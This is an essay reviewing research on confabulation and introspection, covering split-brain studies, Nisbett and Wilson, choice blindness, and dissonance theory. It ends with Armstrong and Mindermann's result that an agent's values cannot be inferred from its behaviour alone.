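A thick bundle of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum joins the brain's two halves, or hemispheres, and surgeons have sometimes cut it to control epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who had studied these "split-brain" patients for some thirty years, reviewed the results in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). Each hemisphere receives images from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the fingers of the opposite hand, and in most patients only the left hemisphere can talk. When Gazzaniga's group flashed a picture on the left, so that only the right hemisphere received it, patients said they had seen nothing, yet they could still point to a similar object.

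In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested how the talking hemisphere explains actions that the other hemisphere starts. They showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right. The patient then chose a related picture with each hand, pointing to a chicken with the right hand to match the claw and a shovel with the left to match the snow. They asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. Only the left hemisphere could answer, and it had no information about the snow. The patient promptly said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

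A *confabulation* is a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that does not come from knowledge of its cause. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that looks for reasons behind events, including the person's own actions, and supplies a reason even when it lacks the facts. The patient was in much the same position as Alexander's module. The talking hemisphere had to work from the hand, the shovel and the claw, and a bystander who had seen the same things might well have guessed the same.

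But the patient lacked access because of the operation. The test shows what a narrator may do when it is cut off from the cause of an action, and leaves open whether narrators in intact brains are cut off too. Gazzaniga thinks that the interpreter is always at work in everyone, and cites a guessing game as support. A light appears at the top of a screen on 80 per cent of trials and at the bottom on the rest, in random order. People try to work out the sequence and predict correctly only 68 per cent of the time, which is the score to expect from someone who says "top" on 80 per cent of trials without knowing which ones:

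0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Always choosing the top would score 80 per cent. Rats tend to do this, and so does the right hemisphere of split-brain patients, while the left hemisphere keeps producing theories about the sequence. This is good evidence that people look for patterns where there are none, but weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because nobody has inside information about a random light.

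The evidence for the interpreter also comes from very few people. The first split-brain studies that Gazzaniga worked on had three patients, and only one patient gave the answer about the shed. He later decided that the first three were unusual, because their right hemispheres could process some language and most people's cannot. One patient, J.W., began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery. Another could speak only from her left hemisphere and write only from her right.

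Researchers also later disputed how complete the separation is. In the 1980s, Jeffrey Holtzman found that each hemisphere could direct attention to certain points on the other's side of the visual field, so some connection remained. Other apparent connections were illusory. When Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, the patient drew a bow and arrow, as if the brain had combined the words. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", the patient drew a sky above a scraper, not a tall building. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word, and the words were combined only on the paper. In the shovel test, the patient's answer suggests that information about the snow had not reached the hemisphere that answered, since a patient who knew about it would have had a much better reason to give.

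### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people with intact brains often do the same thing. Someone who has just recalled their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it, except that it came to them. Yet people readily explain why they took a job or like somebody. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that these explanations come from theories, mostly shared with other people, about what causes what. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that none of their enemies had been there.

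Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence came from shops. Posing as market researchers, they asked passers-by to pick the best of four nightgowns (378 people) or of four pairs of nylon stockings (52 people). The stockings were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, often with a worried glance, as if the interviewer might be mad. They found this effect by accident, after failing to influence the choices by changing how the clothes smelled.

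In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. For instance, learning "ocean–moon" might make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

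In an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier (1931), which Nisbett and Wilson retell, people passed over the true cause for a more plausible one. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, he casually set a cord moving as he walked about, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that Maier had shown to be useless. All of them credited that hint and said the swinging cord had not helped.

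### When outsiders give the same answers

These mistakes show that people can be wrong about causes. To find out where their answers come from, Nisbett and Wilson compared participants' reports with the guesses of people who had only been told about an experiment. In the detergent study, outsiders' guesses about which word pairs would work resembled the students' reports about which had worked. Overall, both disagreed slightly with the pairs' real effects.

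Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most detailed comparison. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The files varied in whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. Readers also varied in whether they expected to meet her. They rated the applicant in four ways and then said how much each of these five details had affected each rating. Outsiders, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked the person.

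A detail's real effect was the difference between the average ratings with and without it. The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses and the real effects. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
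|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that a good academic record makes a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson therefore thought that an accurate report showed awareness of a cause only if it was more accurate than the guess of an outsider given a general description of the situation.

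This is the closest human counterpart to a module that only watches itself. The ratings of liking are better evidence than those of intelligence, because outsiders scored 0.98 on intelligence, which left almost no room for anyone to do better. When two groups make the same mistakes, they are probably using the same theory. Alexander relied on this evidence in *The limits of introspection*.

### How much the experiments can bear

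A difference between groups does not show which individuals an influence affected. In the detergent study, 20 per cent of students who had learned a relevant word pair gave the expected answer, but 10 per cent would have given it anyway. So about half of those who said "Tide" would have said it without the word pair, and "my mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation for them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that participants may often have been right to think something else mattered more. They also tried to allow for this by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. For the eight answers, this ratio ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. Even if some individuals were right, the students as a group could not tell which pairs had worked.

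One of Alexander's readers raised the same problem about an electric shock experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter. Some participants were given a dummy pill and told it would cause trembling and palpitations. On average, they tolerated four times as much current as the others, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only three of the twelve people in the pill group said they had made this connection. The reader wondered whether only those three were affected. If the other nine had behaved like people without the pill, the three would have had to tolerate 13 times as much current to raise the group's average to four times. That seems unlikely, but the published summary lacks the individual figures needed to rule it out.

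Nisbett and Wilson were the first to describe in print the interviews from that experiment and from a similar study of insomnia. For other experiments, they relied on what the researchers Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo told them about questioning participants. They also asked many researchers how closely participants' reports had matched their behaviour in earlier studies, and only three could still supply the figures. All three correlations were close to zero, but the sample is small and may be unrepresentative.

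Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, argued that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position, since a wrong report counted as proof that people lack access to their mental processes and a correct one counted as a lucky guess. The comparison with outsiders largely answers this objection, because the position would be refuted if people consistently beat well-informed outsiders. Smith and Miller's statistical objection is harder to answer. Nisbett and Bellows had compared averages across everyone, and averages can hide individual self-knowledge. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant two points more and the other half two points less, and every reader reports this correctly. The average effect and the average report are both zero, so an outsider who guesses that coffee makes no difference will match both averages while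 being wrong about every reader.

Smith and Miller reanalysed the data from the job-application study by comparing each reader's ratings with her own reports, and found evidence that readers had access to the reasons for their ratings. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), a thesis that reviews the early dispute, describes the correlations as significant but small.

Critics also objected that each participant had seen only one version of the situation. A woman who reads about the spilled coffee never reads about the same applicant without the spill, so she can't compare her reactions. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm (1984) remarked that this design, combined with deception, is ideal for proving that people lack insight. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied that ordinary life is like this too, because we never meet two instructors who differ only in warmth.

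The objection also concedes a good deal, because someone who has to compare two situations to find out what influenced them is studying their own behaviour as an outsider would. By contrast, a module that could read the robot's threshold could identify from a single shot why the laser had fired.

Silins (2021), in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, points out that the stocking study is often misreported. Alexander and many others say the shoppers justified their choice by the quality of the fabric, but Nisbett and Wilson never recorded what reasons they gave. Nisbett and Wilson also suggested that shoppers might have examined the stockings from left to right and favoured whichever pair they saw last. If so, the order mattered rather than the position, and a shopper could truthfully deny that position had influenced her. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, count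 this against the study, because researchers testing awareness have to ask about what affected the choice.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might know exactly how she compared pairs of stockings without knowing why the last pair appealed to her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it helps less with whether a narrator knows why the system acts, since the shopper still doesn't know what swayed her choice.

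Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their studies are therefore better evidence that people can fail to notice an influence than of how often they do.

### Testing one person at a time

Later researchers presented each person with many cases, so that they could calculate what had influenced that individual. MacCoun describes an experiment by Peter White (1980) in which people rated how much they liked 32 fictitious characters and reported how each piece of information affected them. For three of the five traits he tested, people who reported immediately were more accurate than those who reported a week later. That suggests the first group remembered something about how they made the judgement, because a general theory would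 not fade in a week. When White averaged across people as Nisbett and Bellows had, the difference disappeared.

Wright and Rip (1981) had high-school students and their parents rank 32 hypothetical colleges. Each person then described what had mattered to them and what they thought had mattered to the other two family members. Self-reports were more accurate than the guesses about relatives, even though the family members knew one another well and had done the same task.

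Other studies, however, suggest that people guess as an observer would. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's beliefs about what affected their mood differed greatly from the patterns in their records, but were almost identical to outsiders' beliefs. Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982) obtained similar results when they asked people what predicted their mood rather than what affected it, which avoids treating a correlation as a cause. Both studies analysed each person separately, so averaging across people can't explain the mismatch between beliefs and records.

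### Choosing a home a hundred times

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of the same kind in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. In another version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices at the end. Afterwards, they reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

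The researchers estimated what had actually mattered by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices. In the standard model, a home's value is

*V* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>9</sub>*x*<sub>9</sub>

where each *x* is the home's score on one feature, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that feature. To take a case with only two features, suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695, and one that scores 0.6 and 1.0 is worth 0.65. The person takes the bigger home, despite its terrible kitchen. With 100 choices, a computer can work backwards to the weights that fit best.

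Earlier researchers had assumed everyone uses this formula. Morris and colleagues found that it best described only 40 per cent of their participants. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding by a single feature, weighting several features equally, or noting which home was better on each feature and ignoring by how much. The participants also reported which shortcuts they had used.

To find out whether the participants were just inferring their weights from their behaviour, the researchers recruited observers. Each observer saw all 100 of one participant's choices and estimated that person's weights and shortcuts. Only the observers earned more for accurate estimates.

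| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Choosers who reported all their shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Observers analysed | 212 | none | 209 |
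| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | none | about 0.32 |

The choosers identified the right combination of shortcuts more often than the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing, and they beat the observers on both weights and shortcuts. Before revealing the results, Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation between reported and fitted weights for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32.

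These observers knew much more than Nisbett and Wilson's, who had read only brief descriptions. They had the whole record of a person's choices, just as Alexander's module has the whole record of the laser's shots, and they were paid for accuracy. The choosers' advantage over them therefore meets the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for awareness.

People's accuracy could still have come from private theories about themselves that happen to be correct, such as "I would hate a small home", rather than from introspection. Morris and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age and other demographic characteristics. But the researchers accept that they haven't ruled it out.

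Another possibility is that some participants remembered a plan. About half the people in the two home studies decided by a single feature. The instructions had told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report on it. Someone who told themselves early on to go by size, and then did, could report this accurately because the thought had guided the choices. A narrator like this would influence behaviour as well as have access to its causes. Plans this simple can't account for all the results, since people who combined several features were also accurate.

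People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Those who described themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate, so confidence in one's self-knowledge is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### What people can report and what they miss

Morris and colleagues asked about features that were listed in a table and that people had good reason to consider. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that nobody would think of as a reason, such as where a pair of stockings lay. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. People seem to have considerable access to the considerations they deliberately weigh, at least when these are explicit and they report them soon afterwards, but little access to influences that affect their judgement without seeming to be reasons.

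People can fail to notice how their general impression of someone affects their other judgments. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview in which a teacher with a foreign accent behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. Students who saw the cold version insisted that these qualities had made them dislike him, but his coldness had made the qualities seem irritating.

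People also seem to be bad at identifying what causes their everyday moods, probably because many things affect mood at once and people rarely get to test one of them alone. Wilson and Dunn (2004) write in *Self-Knowledge* that people also can't observe the processes behind perception and learning movements, or much of what forms their attitudes and personality. Nobody can describe how they judge depth or balance on a bicycle, for example.

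Introspective access can also vary within a single task. *Limits on Introspection* describes an experiment in which people estimated how long they had taken to respond on each trial. Their estimates closely followed their real response times when they had one task, but when they had two at once, they failed to notice the delay the second task caused. Silins cites experiments by Reyes and Sackur suggesting that people can sometimes tell how they directed their attention in a visual search, and whether they went through items in memory one at a time or all together. So people can introspect on some mental processes, not just their results.

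Training can produce accurate reports without introspection. Nisbett and Wilson noted that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists have some idea of how they weigh evidence, but could get this from the rules they were taught. A broker's description of how a colleague decides might be just as accurate.

Even Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know some things about themselves that outsiders don't, including what they are paying attention to, what they feel and whether they are pursuing a particular intention. This matters for Alexander's argument because a goal is much more like an intention than like the position of a pair of stockings. Someone who walks into a kitchen to make tea usually knows that they came for tea, even if they have no idea why they wanted tea rather than coffee. The review supports Alexander's claim that people often guess why a preference arose, but it doesn't show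 that they must also guess what they are currently trying to do.

His sandwich shop example is closer to these findings than his robot is. The customer who gives low calories as the reason is reporting the kind of consideration that Morris and colleagues' participants reported well. But if the customer had really chosen the shop because it was the last one on the street, they would probably still have cited calories.

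## Does the story people tell change what they then do?

An explanation made up after an action can't have caused that action, but it can still affect the next one. To test this, psychologists give people a false belief about something they have just done, most famously with a card trick, then let them explain the action and record what they choose later.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. Each person pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had turned down instead.

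People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Switches they identified in an interview afterwards brought the total to no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Raters found the reasons people gave after a switch just as emotional, detailed and confident as their other reasons. Some of the reasons given after a switch could only have come from the card in the person's hand, such as liking a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. A few fitted only the original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman on the card looked solemn, so people sometimes still gave their real reason.

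In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, the psychologist Nick Chater argues from these experiments that people have no stable beliefs and desires to find by looking inward, and that the mind improvises explanations whenever someone asks for them. His argument assumes that people really did mistake the wrong face for the one they had chosen.

### Noticing and keeping quiet

Someone who sees the wrong card may say nothing because they trust the experimenter more than their own memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested this with 77 students and a fake computer crash. For some students, an actor playing the researcher fixed the fault confidently. For others, he admitted that he didn't really know how. On the next switched pair, 44 per cent of students who had met the unsure researcher reported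 the switch, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the confident one. The difference had faded by the following switch. Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Petitmengin and others, in which detection rose from 33 to 80 per cent when an interviewer helped people recall how they had chosen.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct challenge. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer switched eight of their choices. People reported 56 per cent of the switches at the time. Later, after the researchers had explained the trick, people picked out 84 per cent of the switched pairs from a sheet and wrongly picked very few others. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a switch, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and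 eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

This memory test is not decisive, because someone could identify a switched pair without having noticed the switch at the time, by remembering which picture they had talked about and seeing that they preferred the other one. But pupils widen when people are surprised, and Grassi and colleagues found that pupils also widened after switches that people did not report. An earlier pupil study by the Swedish group that invented the card trick found widening only after switches that people detected. The two results conflict, and eight switches with five seconds to look at each picture may have made noticing easier than three switches done by sleight of hand.

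If people noticed the switch but didn't say so, choice blindness would be weaker evidence that they lack access to their reasons, since a person who invents a reason to be polite may know the real one. It would still be fairly good evidence that the switch influences later choices. If researchers pick at random which choices to switch, and people later choose differently after a switch, the switch changed what they did, whether or not they noticed it.

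### Choosing again

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again. People repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time when they had received the face they chose, but only 57 per cent of the time when they had received the other one.

At the end, people rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. Without a switch, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the one they had rejected. After a switch, the gap was 0.2 points, mostly because they rated the rejected face higher.

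People might have come to like the rejected face because they had looked at it for longer. In a second experiment, 20 people spent ten seconds holding a face they knew they had rejected, and they still chose their original favourite 78 per cent of the time. Another 20 people, who were given the rejected face as if they had chosen it, chose their original favourite 62 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that extra exposure could not explain the effect. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, in a test that treated each person's choices as independent, so exposure could still account for part of the effect.

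Everyone who was handed a face as their choice in these experiments also had to explain why they had chosen it, so the results can't separate the effect of believing you chose something from the effect of giving reasons for it. The results also concern a second choice made in the same session. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) found a similar short-term change in preferences for faces, but no effect a week later.

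### Answers on the wrong side of the scale

Political opinions ought to be harder to shift than a passing preference for a face. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked Swedish participants how much they agreed with 12 policies, such as returning schools to state control. Participants marked their answers on a line from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", which the researchers treated as 100 millimetres long. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the line.

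Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant. The other half also had to explain why they held that opinion. Anyone could correct an answer, and people corrected about half of the altered ones. They answered the same questions again a few minutes later and again after about a week. There were 140 people in the first experiment and 232 in the second. Analysed together, the two experiments give roughly these average shifts towards the false answer:

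| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and read it out | 20 mm | 10 mm |
| Accepted it and gave reasons for it | 30 mm | 20 mm |
| Corrected it | 3 to 4 mm | under 2 mm |

A week later, between 41 and 47 per cent of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side of the line from the person's original opinion. Nobody had reminded the participants of the false answers, and they had spent the week among their usual friends and news sources.

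Strandberg and colleagues conclude that giving reasons made the change considerably larger. Their evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers chose at random who had to give reasons, but participants decided which altered answers to accept. Those who had to give reasons corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered answers, and the ones they still accepted may have been on subjects they cared less about, where their opinions would have moved more easily anyway. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, giving reasons added only about 3 mm to the change in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. People who spent longer explaining an accepted answer didn't shift further either.

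The evidence for an effect of the false answers themselves is stronger, because the tablet altered answers at random. After a week, people's opinions on the questions with altered answers had moved about 5 mm further than their other opinions in the first experiment, and about 7 mm further in the second. These averages include the altered answers that people corrected, which hardly moved. If the whole effect came from the half that people accepted, those answers shifted by an average of about 9 mm in the first experiment and 15 mm in the second.

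Some of this may be due to memory rather than a change of mind. A person who faces the same question again may recall both their original answer and the false one, and settle somewhere between them. Strandberg and colleagues note that the shifts after a few minutes are about as large as they would be if people chose the midpoint.

A week later, only 12 to 17 per cent of the answers that the tablet had not altered had crossed the middle of the line. This is a problem for Chater, because people should have changed sides much more often if they had no stable opinions and improvised each time. People seem to have an opinion they return to, and a false record of what they said can move them part of the way from it.

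### Inferring an attitude or easing a conflict

The psychologist Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, proposed in the 1960s, fits these results well. It holds that people learn their own attitudes partly by watching what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. When their inner feelings are weak or unclear, they judge their attitudes much as an outside observer would. A person who sees "agree" on their own form, with no sign that anyone made them write it, concludes that they agree. tsvibt describes Bem's theory as closely related to his own hypothesis that people adopt the purposes they read into their past behaviour.

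Bem offered a rival to Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their attitudes and change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. In Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students paid $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35, those paid $20 at −0.05, and those who had told no lie at −0.45.

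Festinger argued that $20 justified the lie but $1 did not, so the students paid $1 eased their discomfort by deciding that they had quite enjoyed themselves. Bem argued that people can infer their own attitudes as an observer would, without feeling any discomfort. An observer who hears a man praise a task for $1 will suppose that he liked it, whereas a payment of $20 is enough to explain the praise. When Bem described the experiment to outsiders, their guesses about the students' attitudes followed the same pattern.

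Dissonance requires a feeling of tension and an existing attitude that conflicts with the action, whereas self-perception works best when the person has no clear attitude beforehand. In *Dissonance and the Pill* (1974), Zanna and Cooper gave people a dummy pill before they wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their opinions to match the essay, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This favours Festinger's dissonance theory, since calmly inferring an attitude from behaviour should not depend on what people expect a pill to do.

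Johansson and colleagues preferred Bem's theory for choice blindness, mainly because their group's pupil study had found no sign of surprise when people missed a switch. Grassi and colleagues later recorded wider pupils after unreported switches, which weakens that argument. *The right face at the wrong place*, a 2023 study, lists other possible explanations, including a wish to be consistent and better memory for things that people believe they chose.

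Another classic test of dissonance contains a statistical error. In the free-choice experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. But someone who has always slightly preferred painting A to painting B might rate them equally at first only because ratings are imprecise. That person will probably choose A, and will probably rate it higher the second time, even if choosing changed nothing. Chen and Risen showed this in 2010 by having people give both ratings before they chose, and found that the gap between the chosen and rejected items still widened from the first rating to the second.

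Newer designs avoid the error by making the choice uninformative. In one experiment reviewed in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, children chose between objects without knowing what they were. The effect still appears in studies of this kind, but it is small. Johansson and colleagues give an average of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for the final ratings in their own face experiment. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, meaningless choices made people like an option more only if they believed they had made the choice themselves, not if they believed a computer had made it. The person's account of who chose therefore seems to matter more than the act of choosing.

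David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of the idea behind Festinger's $1 experiment, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. In 39 laboratories across 19 countries, 4,898 participants wrote an essay. One group argued for a policy they opposed after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse. A second group wrote the same kind of essay without being offered this choice, and a third wrote about something neutral. Dissonance theory predicts that people who freely argue against their own view will change it most. The first two groups did not differ significantly in their final attitudes, but both were more favourable to the policy than the neutral group.

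This result is hard to explain with Bem's theory as well as Festinger's. An observer learns little about someone's opinions from an essay they had to write, so a person who infers their own opinions from their behaviour should also discount such an essay. The part of the effect that did appear can be explained without either theory, since people who have to think of arguments for a policy may find some of them persuasive. If so, a story can change its teller as any good argument would, whether or not the teller believes it is about themselves.

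### From intentions to actions

Ratings and repeated choices are very different from most of what people want to explain about themselves. An intention, such as "I will exercise more", is a story about the future, and researchers have measured how much people's behaviour changes when their intentions change.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experimental tests in which a treatment strengthened one group's intentions and researchers later measured what people did. On average, the treatments changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75 per cent of the untreated group on intention, but only about 64 per cent on behaviour.

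Newer estimates vary with the behaviour. Sheeran, Maki and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Changing Attitudes, Norms, and Self-Efficacy on Health-Related Intentions and Behavior*, analysed 204 experimental tests and found effects of about 0.5 on intentions and between 0.36 and 0.47 on behaviour. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found a much smaller effect on behaviour in experiments on physical activity, where a change of 0.45 in intentions came with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour.

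Even these figures may overstate the effect of intentions. A course that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how, or introduce them to others who do, and either could change their behaviour on its own. Webb and Sheeran also found that intentions had less effect where people had little control over the behaviour or where habits could take over. This fits Velleman's view that a story can change what someone does only when their motives are fairly evenly balanced.

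More specific statements have a larger effect on behaviour. An *implementation intention* links an action to a situation, as in "when I finish breakfast on Monday, I will go for a run". Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) found an average effect size of 0.65 on reaching goals across 94 tests. Effects in everyday settings can be much smaller. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) worked with a company that mailed its employees the times of free flu vaccination clinics. Among employees who received only the times, 33 per cent were vaccinated. The rate was about four percentage points higher among those whose letter also prompted them to write down the date and time they would go.

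### Whether the words do the work

If thoughts are only status messages, as Alexander suggested, adding one should not change what a person does. The 2011 review by Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs was designed to test this kind of claim. It included only experiments that randomly assigned people to think in a certain way and then measured their behaviour. The topics included mental practice, planning, imagining another person's point of view and rehearsing what to say, and the review found effects on behaviour throughout. It also found that these effects were often indirect and delayed, and depended on unconscious processes as well.

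Alexander could reply that the experimenter's instruction also reaches the hidden processes, which then produce both the thought and the action. Random assignment shows that the instruction made a difference, but not that it did so through the person's own thought. The vaccination letters weaken this reply, because everyone received the same clinic times and only some were prompted to turn them into a plan. A defender could still say that the prompt itself caused the effect. But the hidden processes would then be responding to the details of sentences, including sentences people write for themselves. Those sentences would be part of what produces behaviour, just as a status message that a program reads back is part of the program.

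The claim that verbal thoughts have no effect on behaviour is therefore very hard to defend, but a weaker version still holds. People can form a new intention and carry on much as before, particularly when the old behaviour is a habit, and judging by the figures for exercise, they often do.

The changes also differ in kind. The political experiments changed an attitude, or at least an answer on a form, while the vaccination letters changed a single act, and the plan was no longer needed once the person had been to the clinic. Sometimes one act leads to another, and tsvibt cites the finding that people who have agreed to display a small sign are much more likely to accept a big, ugly one with a similar message, as if they had concluded that the cause mattered to them. He also notes that a good deed can have the opposite effect and leave people feeling entitled to a lapse.

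The longest-lasting change in behaviour came from a false story about childhood. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* (2008), researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A minority came to believe it, although they had earlier denied that it happened. These people ate fewer egg salad sandwiches both soon afterwards and four months later. However, they may have differed from the others in some way that also affected what they ate.

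Avoiding one kind of sandwich for four months is a lasting change, but it is closer to a new reflex than to a goal in the strict sense. Someone who had acquired a goal from a false answer about school policy might join a campaign for that policy and, if the campaign collapsed, write to a newspaper instead. Strandberg and colleagues did not measure anything like this. They suggest testing whether people could become more altruistic, fair or patriotic by arguing for values they falsely believe they hold, and say little is known about how such a change would affect behaviour.

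## What follows for people's stated values

Suppose a teacher says that helping the poor matters more to her than anything else, but gives 1 per cent of her salary to charity. In the experiments with switched photographs and altered answers, people sincerely defended opinions they had never expressed, which is a reason to be wary of what she says. One remedy would be to ignore her words and work out her values from her bank statements, as economists infer revealed preferences from choices.

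### Why behaviour can't replace words

The bank statements show what the teacher values only to someone who already knows how well she pursues it. She may value her own comfort and spend her money sensibly. Or she may care most about the poor and keep putting off the donation. The AI researchers Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They start from a person's *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, and split it into two parts. A *reward function* scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. A *planner* turns the scores into actions, and contains all the person's skill and all their biases. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and π the policy, then

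*p*(*R*) = π

An observer can learn at most π. For every possible *R*, some planner *p* produces π, because a planner can ignore the scores it receives and produce π whatever they are.

The blue robot shows how this works. To keep it small, suppose that the camera either gives a high blue reading or doesn't, and that the robot either fires or moves on. Three different robots could then have the same policy:

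| Reading | Action | Score for a competent robot | Score for a perverse robot | Score for a robot with no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Fire | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Blue | Move on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not blue | Fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not blue | Move on | 1 | −1 | 0 |

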